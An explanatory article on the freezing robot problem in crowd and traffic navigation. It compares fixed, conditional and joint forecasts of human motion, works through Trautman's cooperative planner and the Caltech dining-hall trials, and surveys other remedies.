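# The freezing robot problem and the cost of ignoring a robot's influence on people

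## How a robot forecasts people and plans around them

The freezing robot problem is a failure of robot navigation among people. A delivery robot in a crowd, or an automated car in heavy traffic, forecasts where everyone nearby will go, finds that every path might end in a collision, and stops, although a workable path exists. Sometimes it takes a long, pointless detour instead. Trautman and Patel (2020), in *Real Time Crowd Navigation from First Principles of Probability Theory*, trace the name to a 2010 argument that robots freeze because their designers model them and the people around them separately. The term is still in use in *Trajectory Learning with Graph Representations for Social Robot Navigation* (2026), which lists freezing among the failings of rule-based navigation in dense crowds.

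One remedy is to forecast how people will react to the robot. Pedestrians step aside and drivers brake, and a planner that includes these reactions in its forecast will find paths that the frozen robot missed. Such a planner also has an incentive to make people step aside, which some researchers want to remove. Both the freezing and this incentive result from the choice of whether the forecast of people's movements depends on what the robot does.

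### From tracking to motion

*The Integration of Prediction and Planning in Deep Learning Automated Driving Systems* (Hagedorn, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2023) divides automated driving into four tasks. Perception turns sensor readings into a picture of the road and everyone on it. Prediction forecasts where the others will go, planning chooses a path for the automated car, and control turns that path into steering and braking. A robot in a corridor or on a pavement follows much the same sequence.

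A recent car planner shows how the two middle steps fit together. *Driving is a Game* (Distelzweig, Wang and colleagues, 2025) starts from an existing design that marks several target positions on the car's own lane and the lanes beside it, draws smooth curves through them, and pairs the curves with a range of speeds. Each pairing is a candidate path. This design simulates each candidate as if every other vehicle will hold its present velocity, scores the result for collisions, progress and comfort, and picks the candidate with the best score. The score doesn't account for other drivers reacting to the car, a gap that Distelzweig and colleagues set out to fill.

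Trautman (2013), in *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds*, writes the same step in terms of probabilities. Let f stand for the future paths of all the people nearby, f_R for a candidate path of the robot, and z for everything the sensors have recorded so far. The expected cost of a candidate is then

J(f_R | z) = ∫ c(f_R, f) p(f | z) df

Here c(f_R, f) is the length of the robot's path plus the penalties for running into anyone if people take the paths f. The other factor, p(f | z), is the forecast, which gives the probability of each set of human paths given the observations z. The robot takes the candidate path with the lowest expected cost.

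Ideally, the planner would decide in advance what to do after every possible sequence of future observations, since the robot will learn more as it goes. Trautman points out that nobody can solve that problem exactly for a crowd, so planners use a shortcut called receding horizon control. They pick the best fixed path for now, follow it until the next observation arrives, then discard the rest and plan again. Trautman and Patel needed about 0.2 seconds for each round on a laptop. Replanning matters because, in a standard tracking filter, the uncertainty about a person's position grows with every future step that no measurement corrects. A path that looks doubtful now may look fine a moment later, so one cautious round does little harm, but repeatedly reaching the same cautious answer is a problem.

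In some driving systems, a single neural network perceives, forecasts and plans without dividing the work into separate steps. But forecasting first and planning second was the most widely adopted arrangement when Hagedorn and colleagues reviewed the field, and *Perfect Prediction or Plenty of Proposals?* (2025) describes most existing systems the same way.

### What counts as freezing

In Trautman's definition, a robot freezes when its surroundings pass a certain level of complexity and its planner judges all forward paths unsafe. The robot then stops or makes unnecessary manoeuvres, even though a feasible path typically exists. For example, it may make an unnecessary detour when a group of people walks towards it shoulder to shoulder. They would let it through, but it predicts that they will keep walking in line, so it goes round the whole row. In one run in a busy dining hall at Caltech,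 the robot ran into a wall while avoiding the diners. The diners' tracks show people passing between one another.

Hugging the wall therefore counts as freezing, and so does circling a group that would have parted. *Frozone* (2020) uses a definition closer to the everyday meaning of the word, in which the collision-avoidance software finds that every velocity available to the robot may lead to a collision, and the robot halts or oscillates indefinitely. Neither definition depends on the cause of freezing, which researchers dispute. Trautman and Patel blame the separate modelling of robot and people, while *Look Further* (2026) attributes freezing to a conservative policy.

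The definition of freezing should keep the condition that a workable path exists. A robot that stops because a child has run in front of it has not frozen, and people may like a robot that stops. *Look Further* describes a study whose participants rated stopping as the most polite and most trusted of the robot's behaviours, and fast passing as the worst. The condition is also hard to check, because whether a path was workable can depend on how people would have responded if the robot had taken it, which nobody can observe when the robot stands still. The nearest substitute is a comparison with humans. Trautman had operators steer the robot through the dining hall by remote control, while Trautman and Patel compared their planner with recorded pedestrians.

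### Three ways to relate people's paths to the robot's

The forecast p(f | z) in the formula above does not include the robot's candidate path f_R, so the planner predicts the same human movements whichever path it considers. With this fixed forecast, people have priority and the robot must fit into whatever room they leave. *Fully Unified Motion Planning for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) finds the same assumption in automated cars that forecast first and plan second. These cars are designed on the presumption that they will prioritize yielding, which makes their driving overly conservative.

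A fixed forecast still reflects reactions that have already happened. If the car drifts towards a lane and the driver behind slows down, the slowing enters z, the next forecast shows a wider gap, and the car may take it. But the planner cannot drift towards the lane in order to create that gap. Distelzweig and colleagues mention that human drivers deliberately nudge towards a lane to induce the car behind to yield, and that a planner of this kind cannot reproduce this manoeuvre.

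A conditional forecast, p(f | z, f_R), takes the candidate path as an input and so gives a different set of human paths for each candidate. Konstantinidis, Sackmann and colleagues (2025), in *Conditional Prediction by Simulation for Automated Driving*, produce such forecasts by inserting the automated car's candidate paths into a traffic simulation one at a time and letting simulated drivers respond. *PiP* (2020) gives an example in dense traffic, with one forecast of the neighbouring cars for a moderate lane change and another for an aggressive one. According to *INTERACT* (2026), most existing models forecast from past motion alone and ignore what the automated car plans to do.

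Trautman considered the conditional forecast and rejected it because it gives the robot priority. The robot chooses and everyone else adjusts, which makes the robot "obnoxious" and potentially dangerous. That seems right for a forecast in which people always make way, but the notation doesn't require that they do. A conditional forecast can include drivers who never yield, at the rate they occur on the road, and if there are enough of them, the robot will do best to wait.

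A harder problem is that a model trained on recorded traffic learns what tends to follow a move, which may differ from what the move causes. For example, drivers may edge into a lane mostly when they have already seen the car behind slow down. The recordings would then show a gap opening after nearly every attempt, and a robot that edged in without that cue would meet far less cooperation than it had predicted. *Rethinking World Models for Safety-Critical Embodied Systems* (2026) makes the general point that conditioning a forecast on an action does not by itself establish how the world would respond to an action the robot has not taken.

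Trautman's own choice was a joint model, p(f_R, f | z), which treats the robot as one more member of the crowd. The construction starts from a separate forecast for each person and one for the robot. It multiplies them together, and then multiplies the product by an interaction term that shrinks towards zero whenever two paths pass close to each other at the same moment. Collisions become improbable, and combinations in which the paths bend around one another gain in comparison. The planner looks for the most probable combination of all,

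(f_R, f)* = arg max p(f_R, f | z)

and the robot follows its own part of it until the next observation. Everybody gives way a little. If one person refuses, Trautman expects the observations to win out: as the robot comes closer, the evidence that this person is holding course outweighs the initial belief in cooperation, and the robot goes round.

Vemula, Muelling and Oh (2017), in *Modeling Cooperative Navigation in Dense Human Crowds*, kept the joint model but learned the interaction from recordings of real crowds, because they thought a hand-made interaction term might produce paths that no pedestrian would take. Their examples show what such a model has to capture. One walker keeps up her pace because she anticipates the space between three others, another slows down to let someone pass, and a pair walks around the people coming towards them.

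The joint model also leaves open how much cooperation to assume. Distelzweig and colleagues complain that joint methods for cars often assume full compliance and so become overconfident. The joint model and the conditional forecast are also more closely related than Trautman's ranking suggests, since every joint model contains a conditional forecast. Dividing p(f_R, f | z) by p(f_R | z) gives p(f | z, f_R). The larger difference is that a planner using a conditional forecast chooses the robot's path by its score, while a planner using the joint model predicts the robot's path along with everyone else's.

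### A merge in dense traffic

An invented example shows how much a robot's best choice can depend on its forecast. An automated car wants to change lanes in slow, dense traffic, and one driver in the next lane may open a gap. The car can wait or edge in. Waiting is worth 1 point, merging into a gap is worth 10, and a collision is worth −100. The driver opens a gap with probability 0.05 if the car waits and 0.98 if it edges in. For simplicity, suppose the car cannot abort once it starts edging in, so it either gets its gap or hits the other car.

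The first planner uses a fixed forecast. It takes the driver's behaviour when left alone, a gap one time in twenty, and applies that figure to both actions. Edging in then scores

0.05 × 10 + 0.95 × (−100) = −94.5

against 1 for waiting. The car waits, and it goes on waiting until somebody happens to leave room unprompted.

The second planner uses the conditional forecast, so edging in scores

0.98 × 10 + 0.02 × (−100) = 7.8

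and the car goes. Both planners put the same value on every outcome. They differ only in whether the driver's probable response depends on the car.

A better fixed forecast, trained on real traffic, would average over cars that waited and cars that edged in, so it would put the chance of a gap somewhere above 0.05. But edging in beats waiting only when that chance exceeds about 0.92, and the average gets that high only if the forecast is based on the car edging in more than nine times out of ten. Below that threshold, the first planner still waits.

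The example makes the second planner look better than it should by setting the penalty for a collision too low. No operator would accept a crash in one of every fifty merges, and a collision should count for far more than ten successful lane changes. If the penalty is more than 440 points, the second planner waits as well. A planner that forecasts people's reactions therefore moves only when the forecast is certain enough for the stakes. But the rule against aborting makes edging in look much more dangerous than it is. A real car can creep forward, watch the driver and pull back. For a left turn across traffic, which is a similar case, *Rethinking World Models for Safety-Critical Embodied Systems* observes that waiting, creeping and accelerating each change what other road users do, what the car can find out and how much room it has to recover.

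The difference between 0.05 and 0.98 measures the car's influence over the driver. *Interactive Decision Making for Autonomous Vehicles in Dense Traffic* (2019) builds this comparison into a planner, which forecasts the other driver's behavior once without the automated car and once in response to it, and attributes the whole difference to the car. The second planner has the advantage because it expects the driver to yield, and so it moves. It counts 10 points whether the driver waves the car in or brakes in alarm. This is what critics have in mind when they speak of robots manipulating people. The first planner avoids that criticism, but it stays in its lane. Can designers address the criticism without going back to the first planner?

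## The argument that ignoring human reactions makes robots freeze

The planner that never merged in the example above used a forecast that left out the other driver's reaction. *Unfreezing the robot* (Trautman and Krause, 2010) argued that the same omission freezes robots in crowds, and that forecasting each person separately would not fix this, however accurate the forecasts became. At the time, almost everyone forecast people separately. *Sparse Interacting Gaussian Processes* (2017), a later paper by Trautman, describes nearly every navigation study before 2010 as predicting how people would move and then choosing the robot's actions.

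### Why better forecasts are not enough

The argument begins with an explanation that Trautman and Krause rejected, that robots freeze because a tracking filter's forecasts grow more uncertain the further ahead it predicts. If the filter estimates a walker's sideways speed to within 0.3 metres per second, its forecast of her position one second ahead is accurate to within 0.3 metres, which leaves plenty of room in a corridor three metres wide. Five seconds ahead, the margin is 1.5 metres on either side, so she could be anywhere across the corridor. With several walkers, the areas they might occupy overlap until every stretch of floor carries some risk. Trautman and Krause call this an uncertainty explosion.

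If uncertainty alone caused the freezing, more precise forecasts would fix it, and much of the research at the time tried to produce them. Some groups built more detailed models of how individuals walk. The roboticists Du Toit and Burdick instead kept the forecast's uncertainty at the level of the sensor noise. They reasoned that the robot will take new measurements and replan before it gets close to anyone, so the planner can count on those measurements in advance.

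Trautman and Krause answered by asking what the best possible forecast could achieve. Let z_1:T stand for everything the sensors will have recorded by the end of the trip, at time T. A planner that could see all of this before setting out would choose the cheapest path for that particular future. Its average cost over all possible futures would be

E[ min J(f_R | z_1:T) ]

where the minimum runs over the robot's paths f_R and the expectation E runs over the futures. A real planner has to choose with less information, so it cannot do better than this on average. The expression is therefore a lower bound on the cost of any planner. Trautman and Patel, who reprinted the derivation ten years later, stand by its conclusion that in a dense crowd even this bound can be prohibitively high.

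Two invented cases show when foresight helps a robot in a crowd and when it doesn't. In the first, one person walks down a corridor towards the robot and is equally likely to keep to the left or the right. Travelling down the free side carries a penalty of 6 points, and a collision adds 100. A planner that must commit to a side now faces an expected penalty of 56 whichever it picks, while a planner with perfect foresight incurs only 6. The 50-point difference is due entirely to uncertainty. In the second case, five people walk abreast and fill the corridor, and the forecast is that they will continue that way. Every path forward carries a penalty of 106, with or without foresight.

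Trautman's thesis puts this in a general form. If the planner knows everyone's future track exactly, the expected cost is just the cost of steering the robot between those fixed tracks. As more people enter a room of fixed size, their tracks fill it and the lowest available cost rises without limit. Uncertainty about the tracks can only add to that cost. The number of people is only a rough guide to whether the robot can get through, because a large crowd standing along the walls leaves the middle open, while a few friends walking abreast can block a corridor. Trautman mentions configurations of both kinds.

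The abstract of the 2010 paper claims that individual forecasts and their uncertainty "have little to do with" freezing. This is stronger than the argument supports. The bound shows that a robot would still freeze in some crowds if uncertainty were removed, but uncertainty could still cause much of the freezing in practice, as it does in the first corridor. Trautman is more careful in his thesis, where he grants that sharper forecasts work up to a certain crowd density.

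A crowd that reacts to the robot also has no single future to foresee. The five people might part if the robot approached and stay abreast if it held back. The calculation gets a single future by assuming that people's tracks stay the same whatever the robot does. In such a crowd, the robot would be right to stop, and it wouldn't count as frozen because no workable path would exist. Real people do react, and the robot freezes because the planner's forecast leaves this out. Trautman and Krause therefore concluded that the planning problem itself was badly posed.

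### A model in which people make room

Trautman and Krause used overhead footage of pedestrians outside a university building in Zurich. In one sequence, a group walks down the frame shoulder to shoulder while one person walks up towards them. The group's projected paths run close together before they notice this person, but moments later they have spread out to leave a wide opening. Trautman and Krause call this joint collision avoidance, and they built the joint model described earlier, interacting Gaussian processes, to predict it.

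A Gaussian process here is a probability distribution over whole paths. It assigns a probability to each smooth curve that could continue the positions observed so far. Recorded tracks determine how straight and smooth the curves usually are. If the designers know where a person is heading, they can enter the destination as if it were a future measurement, which reduces the uncertainty along the whole path.

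Written out with these distributions, the joint model is

p(f_R, f | z) = (1/Z) · ψ(f_R, f) · p(f_R | z_R) · ∏ p(f_i | z_i)

Here p(f_i | z_i) is the Gaussian process for person i, which uses observations of that person alone, and the product ∏ runs over everyone in the crowd. The robot has a distribution of its own, p(f_R | z_R), and Z is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. The paths influence one another only through ψ, the interaction potential:

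ψ(f_R, f) = ∏ [ 1 − α · exp( −d_ij(τ)² / 2h² ) ]

This product runs over every pair i and j, with the robot included, and over every future time step τ. The distance between the pair at that moment is d_ij(τ). The number α, between 0 and 1, sets the strength of the repulsion, and h sets its range. Trautman used values of α from 0.9 to 0.99 and took h from the closest approach he observed between two pedestrians. (His printed formula omits the square on the distance, but his plot of the function includes it.)

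With α at 0.99, two paths that meet at the same moment get a factor of 0.01, which makes that combination a hundred times less probable. The factor is 0.40 at a distance of h, 0.87 at 2h, and 0.99 at 3h, where the interaction has practically vanished. Because the factors multiply over time, two paths that stay h apart for five steps are penalized about as much as two that collide once, so the model penalizes a brief close pass much less than a long one.

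In the corridor with five people abreast, the most probable path for each person and for the robot, considered separately, is straight ahead. These paths collide, so ψ reduces the probability of the combination to almost zero. In another combination, the two people in the middle drift apart and the robot passes between them. These small departures from the most probable paths reduce the joint probability much less than a collision does. The most probable joint outcome therefore contains a gap, and the robot heads for it.

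Nobody can compute this distribution exactly, so Trautman's program approximates it. The program draws a random path for every person and for the robot from their separate models, scores the set of paths by ψ, and repeats this many times. When the robot and a person meet head-on, the distribution has two peaks, one for passing on each side. The robot picks one side, but nothing in the formula ensures that the person picks the matching side, so the robot has to rely on replanning. People have the same trouble with each other and shuffle from side to side until one of them commits.

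Trautman also used the formula to build a non-cooperative planner for comparison. It replaces each person's range of possible paths with the single most probable path, m_i, and then chooses only the robot's:

f_R* = arg max ψ(f_R, m_1, …, m_n) · p(f_R | z_R)

This planner uses the same kind of path model and the same potential, but it assumes that people never adjust their paths to the robot. It also treats its predictions as certain, so its failures can come from a wrong prediction but not from an uncertainty explosion. Because it relies on one predicted path per person, it may nearly hit someone who turns unexpectedly towards the pizza counter, which has nothing to do with freezing. Trautman argues that planners that allow for uncertainty would do even worse, because their calculated costs are higher. However, he didn't run them, and a higher calculated cost need not mean worse driving.

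He first compared the two planners on ten crossings from the Zurich footage. Each planner got the start and end points of a pedestrian who had walked through the crowd, while everyone else moved as recorded. The non-cooperative planner took the longer path in all ten. Its paths averaged 403 pixels, compared with 370 for the cooperative planner and 378 for the pedestrians. A person's shoulders span about 13 pixels, so the non-cooperative planner took a fairly mild detour of two or three shoulder widths compared with the cooperative planner.

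The footage is also a poor test of the claim about perfect foresight. People had already made room for the pedestrian whose place the planner took, so a planner given every recorded track in advance would have found the gap without modeling cooperation. The comparison shows that separate path models fail to anticipate the gap, but it doesn't show whether better forecasts that still ignore cooperation would have been enough.

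Trautman and Patel repeated the exercise in 2020 with 181 short crossings and a better search method. In 5% of runs, their cooperative planner passed closer to someone than any two pedestrians in the footage had passed to each other, and in 1% its path was more than a quarter longer than the human's. The dynamic window approach, a widely used reactive planner, passed that close in 24% of runs and took a path that long in 48%. With a cruder search, which picked the best of 100,000 random samples, the cooperative model passed that close in 17% of runs and took long detours in 62%, more often than the reactive planner. Modelling cooperation therefore helps only if the robot can find the cooperative solution in the time available.

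Trautman and Patel avoided simulated crowds because they distrusted them. In one popular simulator, the crude version had no collisions because the simulated people gave way too easily.

### The cafeteria trials

Neither a recording nor a simulator could show how people would respond to an actual robot, so Trautman, Ma and colleagues sent one through a Caltech dining hall at lunchtime. They published the results in 2013 in *Robot Navigation in Dense Human Crowds*, and Trautman's thesis covers the same trials at greater length. The robot had to travel 6 metres across a 20-square-metre area between a buffet, a pizza station and a soda fountain. Diners came and went freely, though signs at the doors warned them about the robot and the filming.

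Three overhead stereo cameras tracked the crowd. The planners accounted for only the five people most likely to collide with the robot, because including all thirty or so would have made replanning too slow. The robot's top speed was 0.3 metres per second. It was originally a low base with a camera on a single arm, and diners hardly noticed it once the crowd exceeded 0.3 people per square metre. The researchers gave it extra arms to fill out a human-sized torso, a tablet for a face, and a sun hat.

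Over about three months, Trautman and colleagues collected 488 runs out of roughly 800 attempts. Of these, 126 used the non-cooperative planner, 89 the basic cooperative planner, 108 a multiple-goal cooperative planner and 80 a reactive planner. In the other 85, one of six human operators steered the robot by remote control. The basic cooperative planner assumes that each diner has one known destination. The multiple-goal version used earlier tracks to learn where people linger and in what order they visit the food stations, then weighted the possible destinations by how well each explained a diner's movements so far. The non-cooperative planner also used this multiple-goal model.

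A run counted as unsafe if it ended in an emergency stop. An operator walked within a few metres of the robot. The operator stopped it when it came within 1 metre of a person or a wall and neither side seemed to be making progress towards avoiding a collision. The non-cooperative planner was unsafe in 63% of its runs, the basic cooperative planner in 28% and the multiple-goal one in 19%.

The basic cooperative planner needed fewer emergency stops than the non-cooperative planner, even though it had a poorer model of where people were going. Trautman and colleagues take this as evidence that modelling cooperation matters more than modelling individuals well. This result bears most directly on the 2010 argument.

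Crowd density complicates the comparison. Trautman and colleagues report unsafe runs in seven bands of average density, listed in the following table from thinnest to densest. The approximate densities, in people per square metre, come from their description.

| Density band | Non-cooperative | Basic cooperative | Multiple-goal cooperative |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (thinnest) | 5 of 19 | 2 of 12 | 2 of 30 |
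| 2 (from about 0.3) | 12 of 22 | 1 of 11 | 6 of 28 |
| 3 | 12 of 16 | 4 of 10 | 2 of 13 |
| 4 (from about 0.55) | 17 of 21 | 3 of 5 | 2 of 7 |
| 5 (approaching 0.8) | 19 of 21 | 4 of 5 | 4 of 9 |
| 6 (above 0.8) | 7 of 8 | 6 of 7 | 3 of 3 |
| 7 (densest) | 8 of 8 | 5 of 7 | 2 of 2 |
| Remaining runs | 0 of 11 | 0 of 32 | 0 of 16 |

The planners faced different mixtures of crowd densities. More than a third of the basic cooperative runs fall in the last row, presumably in nearly empty conditions where nothing went wrong, compared with fewer than a tenth of the non-cooperative runs. Applying each cooperative planner's rate in each band to the non-cooperative planner's mixture of crowds gives a rough correction. The unsafe share is then about 42% for the basic planner and 32% for the multiple-goal planner, compared with 63% for the non-cooperative planner. The non-cooperative planner was therefore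 perhaps twice as likely as the multiple-goal planner to need an emergency stop, rather than more than three times as likely, as in the raw figures. The corrected figures are unreliable because they depend on a handful of runs in the densest bands, but the planners' ranking is unchanged.

Ten times a second, the reactive planner forecast the crowd half a second ahead, which is about how long the robot needed to stop from full speed. It then considered several speeds along a straight line to the goal, rejected any with a collision probability above 0.3, and took the fastest that remained. The robot never needed an emergency stop, but in a crowd denser than 0.55 people per square metre it stood still and waited for the diners to disperse.

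The human operators always got through, and at most densities the multiple-goal planner was nearly as fast. The operators' runs also help show that workable paths existed. The operators did, however, describe densities above 0.8 as extremely difficult.

### What the emergency stops measured

The two baselines failed differently. The reactive planner halted, which is freezing in the everyday sense. When the non-cooperative planner found no way through the middle, it tended to creep along the walls, and the robot could not steer precisely enough to avoid scraping them. Both count as freezing under Trautman's definition, but the wall-hugging led to so many emergency stops partly because the area with reliable tracking was only about 2.5 metres wide. On an open plaza, the same planner might have made a long, safe detour, which the study would have recorded as a slow run.

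Another reason the reactive planner's halts are weak evidence about cooperation is that it could only drive straight ahead. It could not steer around someone in its way, whatever it predicted about their reactions. A reactive planner that could turn might have coped with denser crowds. Trautman and colleagues deliberately kept theirs simple to see how far the simplest design would get, and they regard the non-cooperative planner as its more general counterpart.

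The reactive robot also gave the diners less to respond to. Whenever the cooperative robot had to stop moving forward, it kept turning on the spot as it searched for a new path. One diner worked out what it was doing and moved round with it, staying in front of it, which the researchers called the "robot dance". The reactive robot just stopped, and Trautman and colleagues observe that people find it hard to tell whether a motionless robot is waiting for them or switched off. Some of the cooperation may have come from the cooperative robot's visible searching, regardless of what its forecast contained.

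Trautman, who had designed the cooperative planners, called the emergency stops in every run. The rule left him considerable discretion in dense crowds. At 0.8 people per square metre, two or three people are within 1 metre of the robot on average, so the distance condition was nearly always met and he had to judge whether the robot and the diners seemed to be resolving the situation themselves. He tried to behave the same way in every run, and he acknowledges that his presence probably affected the crowd. If people give way more readily to a robot with an attendant, the planner that depends on this would benefit most.

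It is also unclear whether the cooperative planners succeeded because they forecast cooperation accurately or because they were bolder. They headed into the middle of the crowd and people moved, but people might have moved for any planner that did the same. To separate the two explanations, the researchers would have needed to test a planner that was equally willing to advance but had no model of cooperation, and they didn't. They reported the robot's stops and travel times, but not how far diners stepped aside or how long they waited, so a robot that shared the space politely could have scored the same as one that shoved its way through.

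Trautman also tried reciprocal velocity obstacles, a planner that assumes cooperation. The method comes from multi-robot coordination, and it has every robot do part of the work of avoiding the others. It was unsafe even with a single pedestrian, sometimes failing to respond to a person walking straight at the robot, and he dropped it before the main trials. He blames noisy tracking data and the method's assumption that everyone chooses velocities by a set rule, which people don't. This suggests that assuming people will cooperate isn't enough if the model is wrong about how they do it.

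### Density thresholds, and the step to traffic

The non-cooperative planner seems to become less safe gradually as crowd density rises, although Trautman's definition of freezing suggests a sharp threshold. Its share of unsafe runs rises from about a quarter in the lowest density band to just over half near 0.3 people per square metre, four-fifths near 0.55 and nine-tenths near 0.8. Trautman and Patel say that planning separately from the people reduces safety at every density. In the lowest band, the non-cooperative planner was unsafe in 5 of 19 runs and the multiple-goal planner in 2 of 30, which fits their claim, although the numbers are small.

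The reactive planner does have a threshold, at 0.55 people per square metre, but it would differ for another robot or setting. The robot would presumably have stopped in thinner crowds if the limit on the probability of collision had been stricter than 0.3, and kept going in denser ones if it had been allowed to steer. At the highest densities, cooperation helps less or not at all. Above 0.8 people per square metre, the multiple-goal cooperative planner failed in all five of its runs, the basic cooperative planner in 11 of 14, and the non-cooperative planner in 15 of 16. People standing nearly shoulder to shoulder may have nowhere to step, in which case a model that predicts they will make room is also wrong.

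This evidence all comes from one slow robot in one dining hall, but the reasoning behind the perfect-foresight bound applies well enough to roads. If every gap in a stream of traffic is shorter than the car that wants to enter it, even a perfect forecast of drivers who ignore that car will not reveal a usable gap. Trautman and Patel suggest that developers of automated cars accepted this late. They say the industry was reluctant to discuss models that couple the car with other drivers until about 2017, when it had to deal with merging and intersections, though they admit this is a generalisation.

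The cafeteria's numbers do not carry over to traffic, because people per square metre is a poor description of a stream of vehicles in which speed, lanes and right of way decide who can move. A diner can step aside in any direction, while a driver in a queue can do little except brake or hold back. The robot could halt almost at once from 0.3 metres per second, so it risked little by trying a gap that failed to open. A car that commits to a gap at speed cannot stop as quickly. Only observations of traffic can establish how often drivers would open a gap for it and how hard they would have to brake.

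## Other explanations of freezing and other cures

A robot can freeze in front of a single pedestrian. *Frozone* describes simulated trials in which one person walked towards the robot at 1 metre per second from 3 metres away, then halted in front of it. Three existing planners got stuck or oscillated in every trial. A fourth steered round the person every time without needing them to step aside, so modelling cooperation was not necessary to avoid this kind of freezing.

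Trautman and Krause's argument about perfect foresight applies to crowds so dense that no path exists unless people make room. Many robots work in thinner crowds, where they may freeze because their forecasts are too vague, their safety rules are based on the worst case, or they react too late. Engineers can work on all three problems without modelling how people respond to the robot.

### Planning on measurements the robot has not made yet

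Du Toit (2010), in *Robot Motion Planning in Dynamic, Cluttered, and Uncertain Environments*, objected that planners of the time ignored the information a robot would gather on its way. Du Toit and Burdick (2012), in *Robot Motion Planning in Dynamic, Uncertain Environments*, accounted for that information in the plan. For each future step, their planner assumes the robot will take a measurement with its sensors' expected accuracy, and reduces the predicted uncertainty accordingly. It can do this in advance because, in a standard tracking filter, the uncertainty left after a measurement depends on the sensor's accuracy, not on the reading.

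Suppose a walker's position drifts unpredictably by about 0.3 metres each second, and the sensor locates her to within 0.1 metres. Write P for the variance of her estimated position now, q = 0.09 for the variance that each second adds, and r = 0.01 for the variance of the sensor. Without further measurements, the variance after five seconds is P + 5q, or about 0.46 if P starts at 0.01. That is a standard deviation of 0.68 metres. If the planner allows for one measurement per second, each second changes the variance to

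P′ = (P + q) · r / (P + q + r)

which settles at about 0.009, a standard deviation of just under 0.1 metres. A planner that leaves two standard deviations on either side of her would block off 2.7 metres of a 3-metre corridor in the first case and 0.4 metres in the second.

Du Toit and Burdick also set a limit on the probability of a collision, and the narrower forecast keeps more paths within that limit. In simple simulated scenes, their method did better than classical planners. They also simulated agents that had several possible behaviours and interacted with the robot in basic ways, so they did account for some influence.

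The planner risks overconfidence because it narrows the spread around the path it expects the walker to take. If the walker turns, the next measurement moves the whole forecast, and the robot needs enough room to respond. Trautman and Patel maintain that limiting uncertainty cannot prevent freezing, and they cite the Caltech dining-hall trials, but those trials tested a simpler non-cooperative planner, not Du Toit and Burdick's.

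### Forecasts that widen when people act unexpectedly

Some people are easier to predict than others. Lu, Bui and colleagues (2026), in *Fast Confidence-Aware Human Prediction via Hardware-accelerated Bayesian Inference for Safe Robot Navigation*, adjust the forecast to how well each person has matched it so far. They assume that a person at position z is heading for some goal g and chooses a movement u with probability

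π(u | z; β, g) ∝ exp( β · Q(z, u; g) )

Here Q scores how well the movement serves the goal, and β measures how reliably the person picks high-scoring movements. The forecast narrows as β grows and spreads over every direction as β approaches zero. The program isn't given β or g, so it starts by assigning equal probability to every combination and updates those probabilities after each observation.

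For example, suppose a step towards the goal scores 2 points more than a step aside, and β is either 1.5 or 0.1. The model gives the step towards the goal a probability of 95% if β is 1.5 and 55% if it is 0.1. If the person steps aside, the probability the program assigns to the lower β rises from 50% to about 90%. The predicted chance that the next step heads for the goal drops from 75% to 59%, so the forecast becomes wider.

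Earlier versions of this method were slow, so the robots had to drive slowly too. Lu and colleagues follow 8,192 sampled futures in parallel on a graphics processor and can update one person's forecast about 125 times a second. They then had a small wheeled robot patrol a 9.6 by 5.4 metre room while people walked between assigned spots.

At first, the robot was too cautious around several people because the forecasts covered most of the free floor. This is direct evidence that loose forecasts cause freezing. The remedy was to stop considering fast movements for any person the camera showed standing still. The robot then averaged 0.7 metres per second with forecasts for five people, and reached 1.1 with a different planner. When the first planner found no collision-free path in time, the robot kept to its previous path, so a failed search did not by itself stop it.

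Lu and colleagues also saw near-misses, which they attribute to tracking errors and to people who didn't fit the model. People often changed course in response to the robot, and the forecast didn't account for this. Their cooperation may have helped the robot, so the experiment shows that a better forecast can reduce excessive caution, but not that the forecast alone produced the results.

### Safety rules that assume the worst

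A robot can also freeze because its safety rule is too strict. Reachability analysis calculates whether the robot still has some way to avoid a collision, given how it and the obstacles can move. Derajić (2026), in *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation*, expresses the result as a present distance minus a correction:

V(x) = d(x) − c(x), with c(x) ≥ 0

The state x covers the robot and its surroundings, and d(x) is the distance to the nearest obstacle. The correction c(x) accounts for the robot's speed, heading and ability to brake or turn. The robot can still avoid a collision if V is positive, but under the assumed model it cannot if V is negative. For a robot that drives straight at a wall and can only brake, the correction is its stopping distance, v²/2a. At 2 metres per second, with braking of 1 metre per second squared, the stopping distance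 is 2 metres, so a robot 1 metre from the wall has V = −1 and will hit it.

Around people, how restrictive a safety rule is depends on which movements the model allows them. Suppose the rule must guard against any pedestrian turning and walking straight at the robot at 1.4 metres per second for 2 seconds. A robot that can back away at 0.3 metres per second needs 2.2 metres of clearance to rule out contact. In a crowd of half a person per square metre, a circle of that radius contains seven or eight people. Almost every position would be unsafe under this rule, although pedestrians hardly ever try to walk into robots. Designers can relax the rule by limiting it to movements that people are likely to make.

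One of Derajić's controllers uses predicted obstacle motion. The full calculation takes too long to repeat in every new scene, so neural networks learn the correction c(x) offline from solved examples. In simulations and in tests on ground robots and drones, the controllers avoided collisions better than geometric and hand-designed rules, especially around moving obstacles. This doesn't establish that they freeze less, since a robot can also avoid collisions by stopping early.

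Busellato, Cunico and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty Aware-Predictive Control Barrier Functions*, address the same problem for robot arms that work beside people. They say that worst-case safety zones make the arms brake unnecessarily and delay the work. Their controller forecasts the path of a person's palm, estimates how uncertain each future position is, and adjusts the safety margin accordingly. A control barrier function enforces this margin by altering the arm's commands to keep it out of the unsafe region. They report about a tenth as many violations of the safe space as with existing barrier methods. For repeatable tests, they had a second robot move a mock hand, which would not flinch or give way as a person's might.

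### Turning away before the robot gets stuck

*Frozone* tries to keep the robot away from places where it could freeze. The program picks out the pedestrians ahead who are crossing the robot's path, moving more slowly than the robot, or directly in front of it. It predicts where they will be a moment later and treats the smallest convex area containing those positions as a potential freezing zone. The robot turns if it is about to enter the zone and come too close to someone.

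The program compares two turns and chooses the smaller. One takes the robot out of the zone with the least deviation from its goal. The other points the robot at the nearest pedestrian's current position, so it passes behind them because they will have moved on by the time it arrives. This method never froze in the head-on trials. The other three planners still froze in 81 to 100% of trials when the pedestrian started from 4 metres away, which gave the robots more time.

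The results in simulated crowds are less impressive. In a corridor with 15 pedestrians, the *Frozone* robot reached its goal without a collision in 60% of attempts, compared with 40% for the dynamic window approach, the standard reactive planner. With five people walking at random, both had a 60% success rate, while a learned policy had 70%. The measured freezing rates come only from the trials with one pedestrian.

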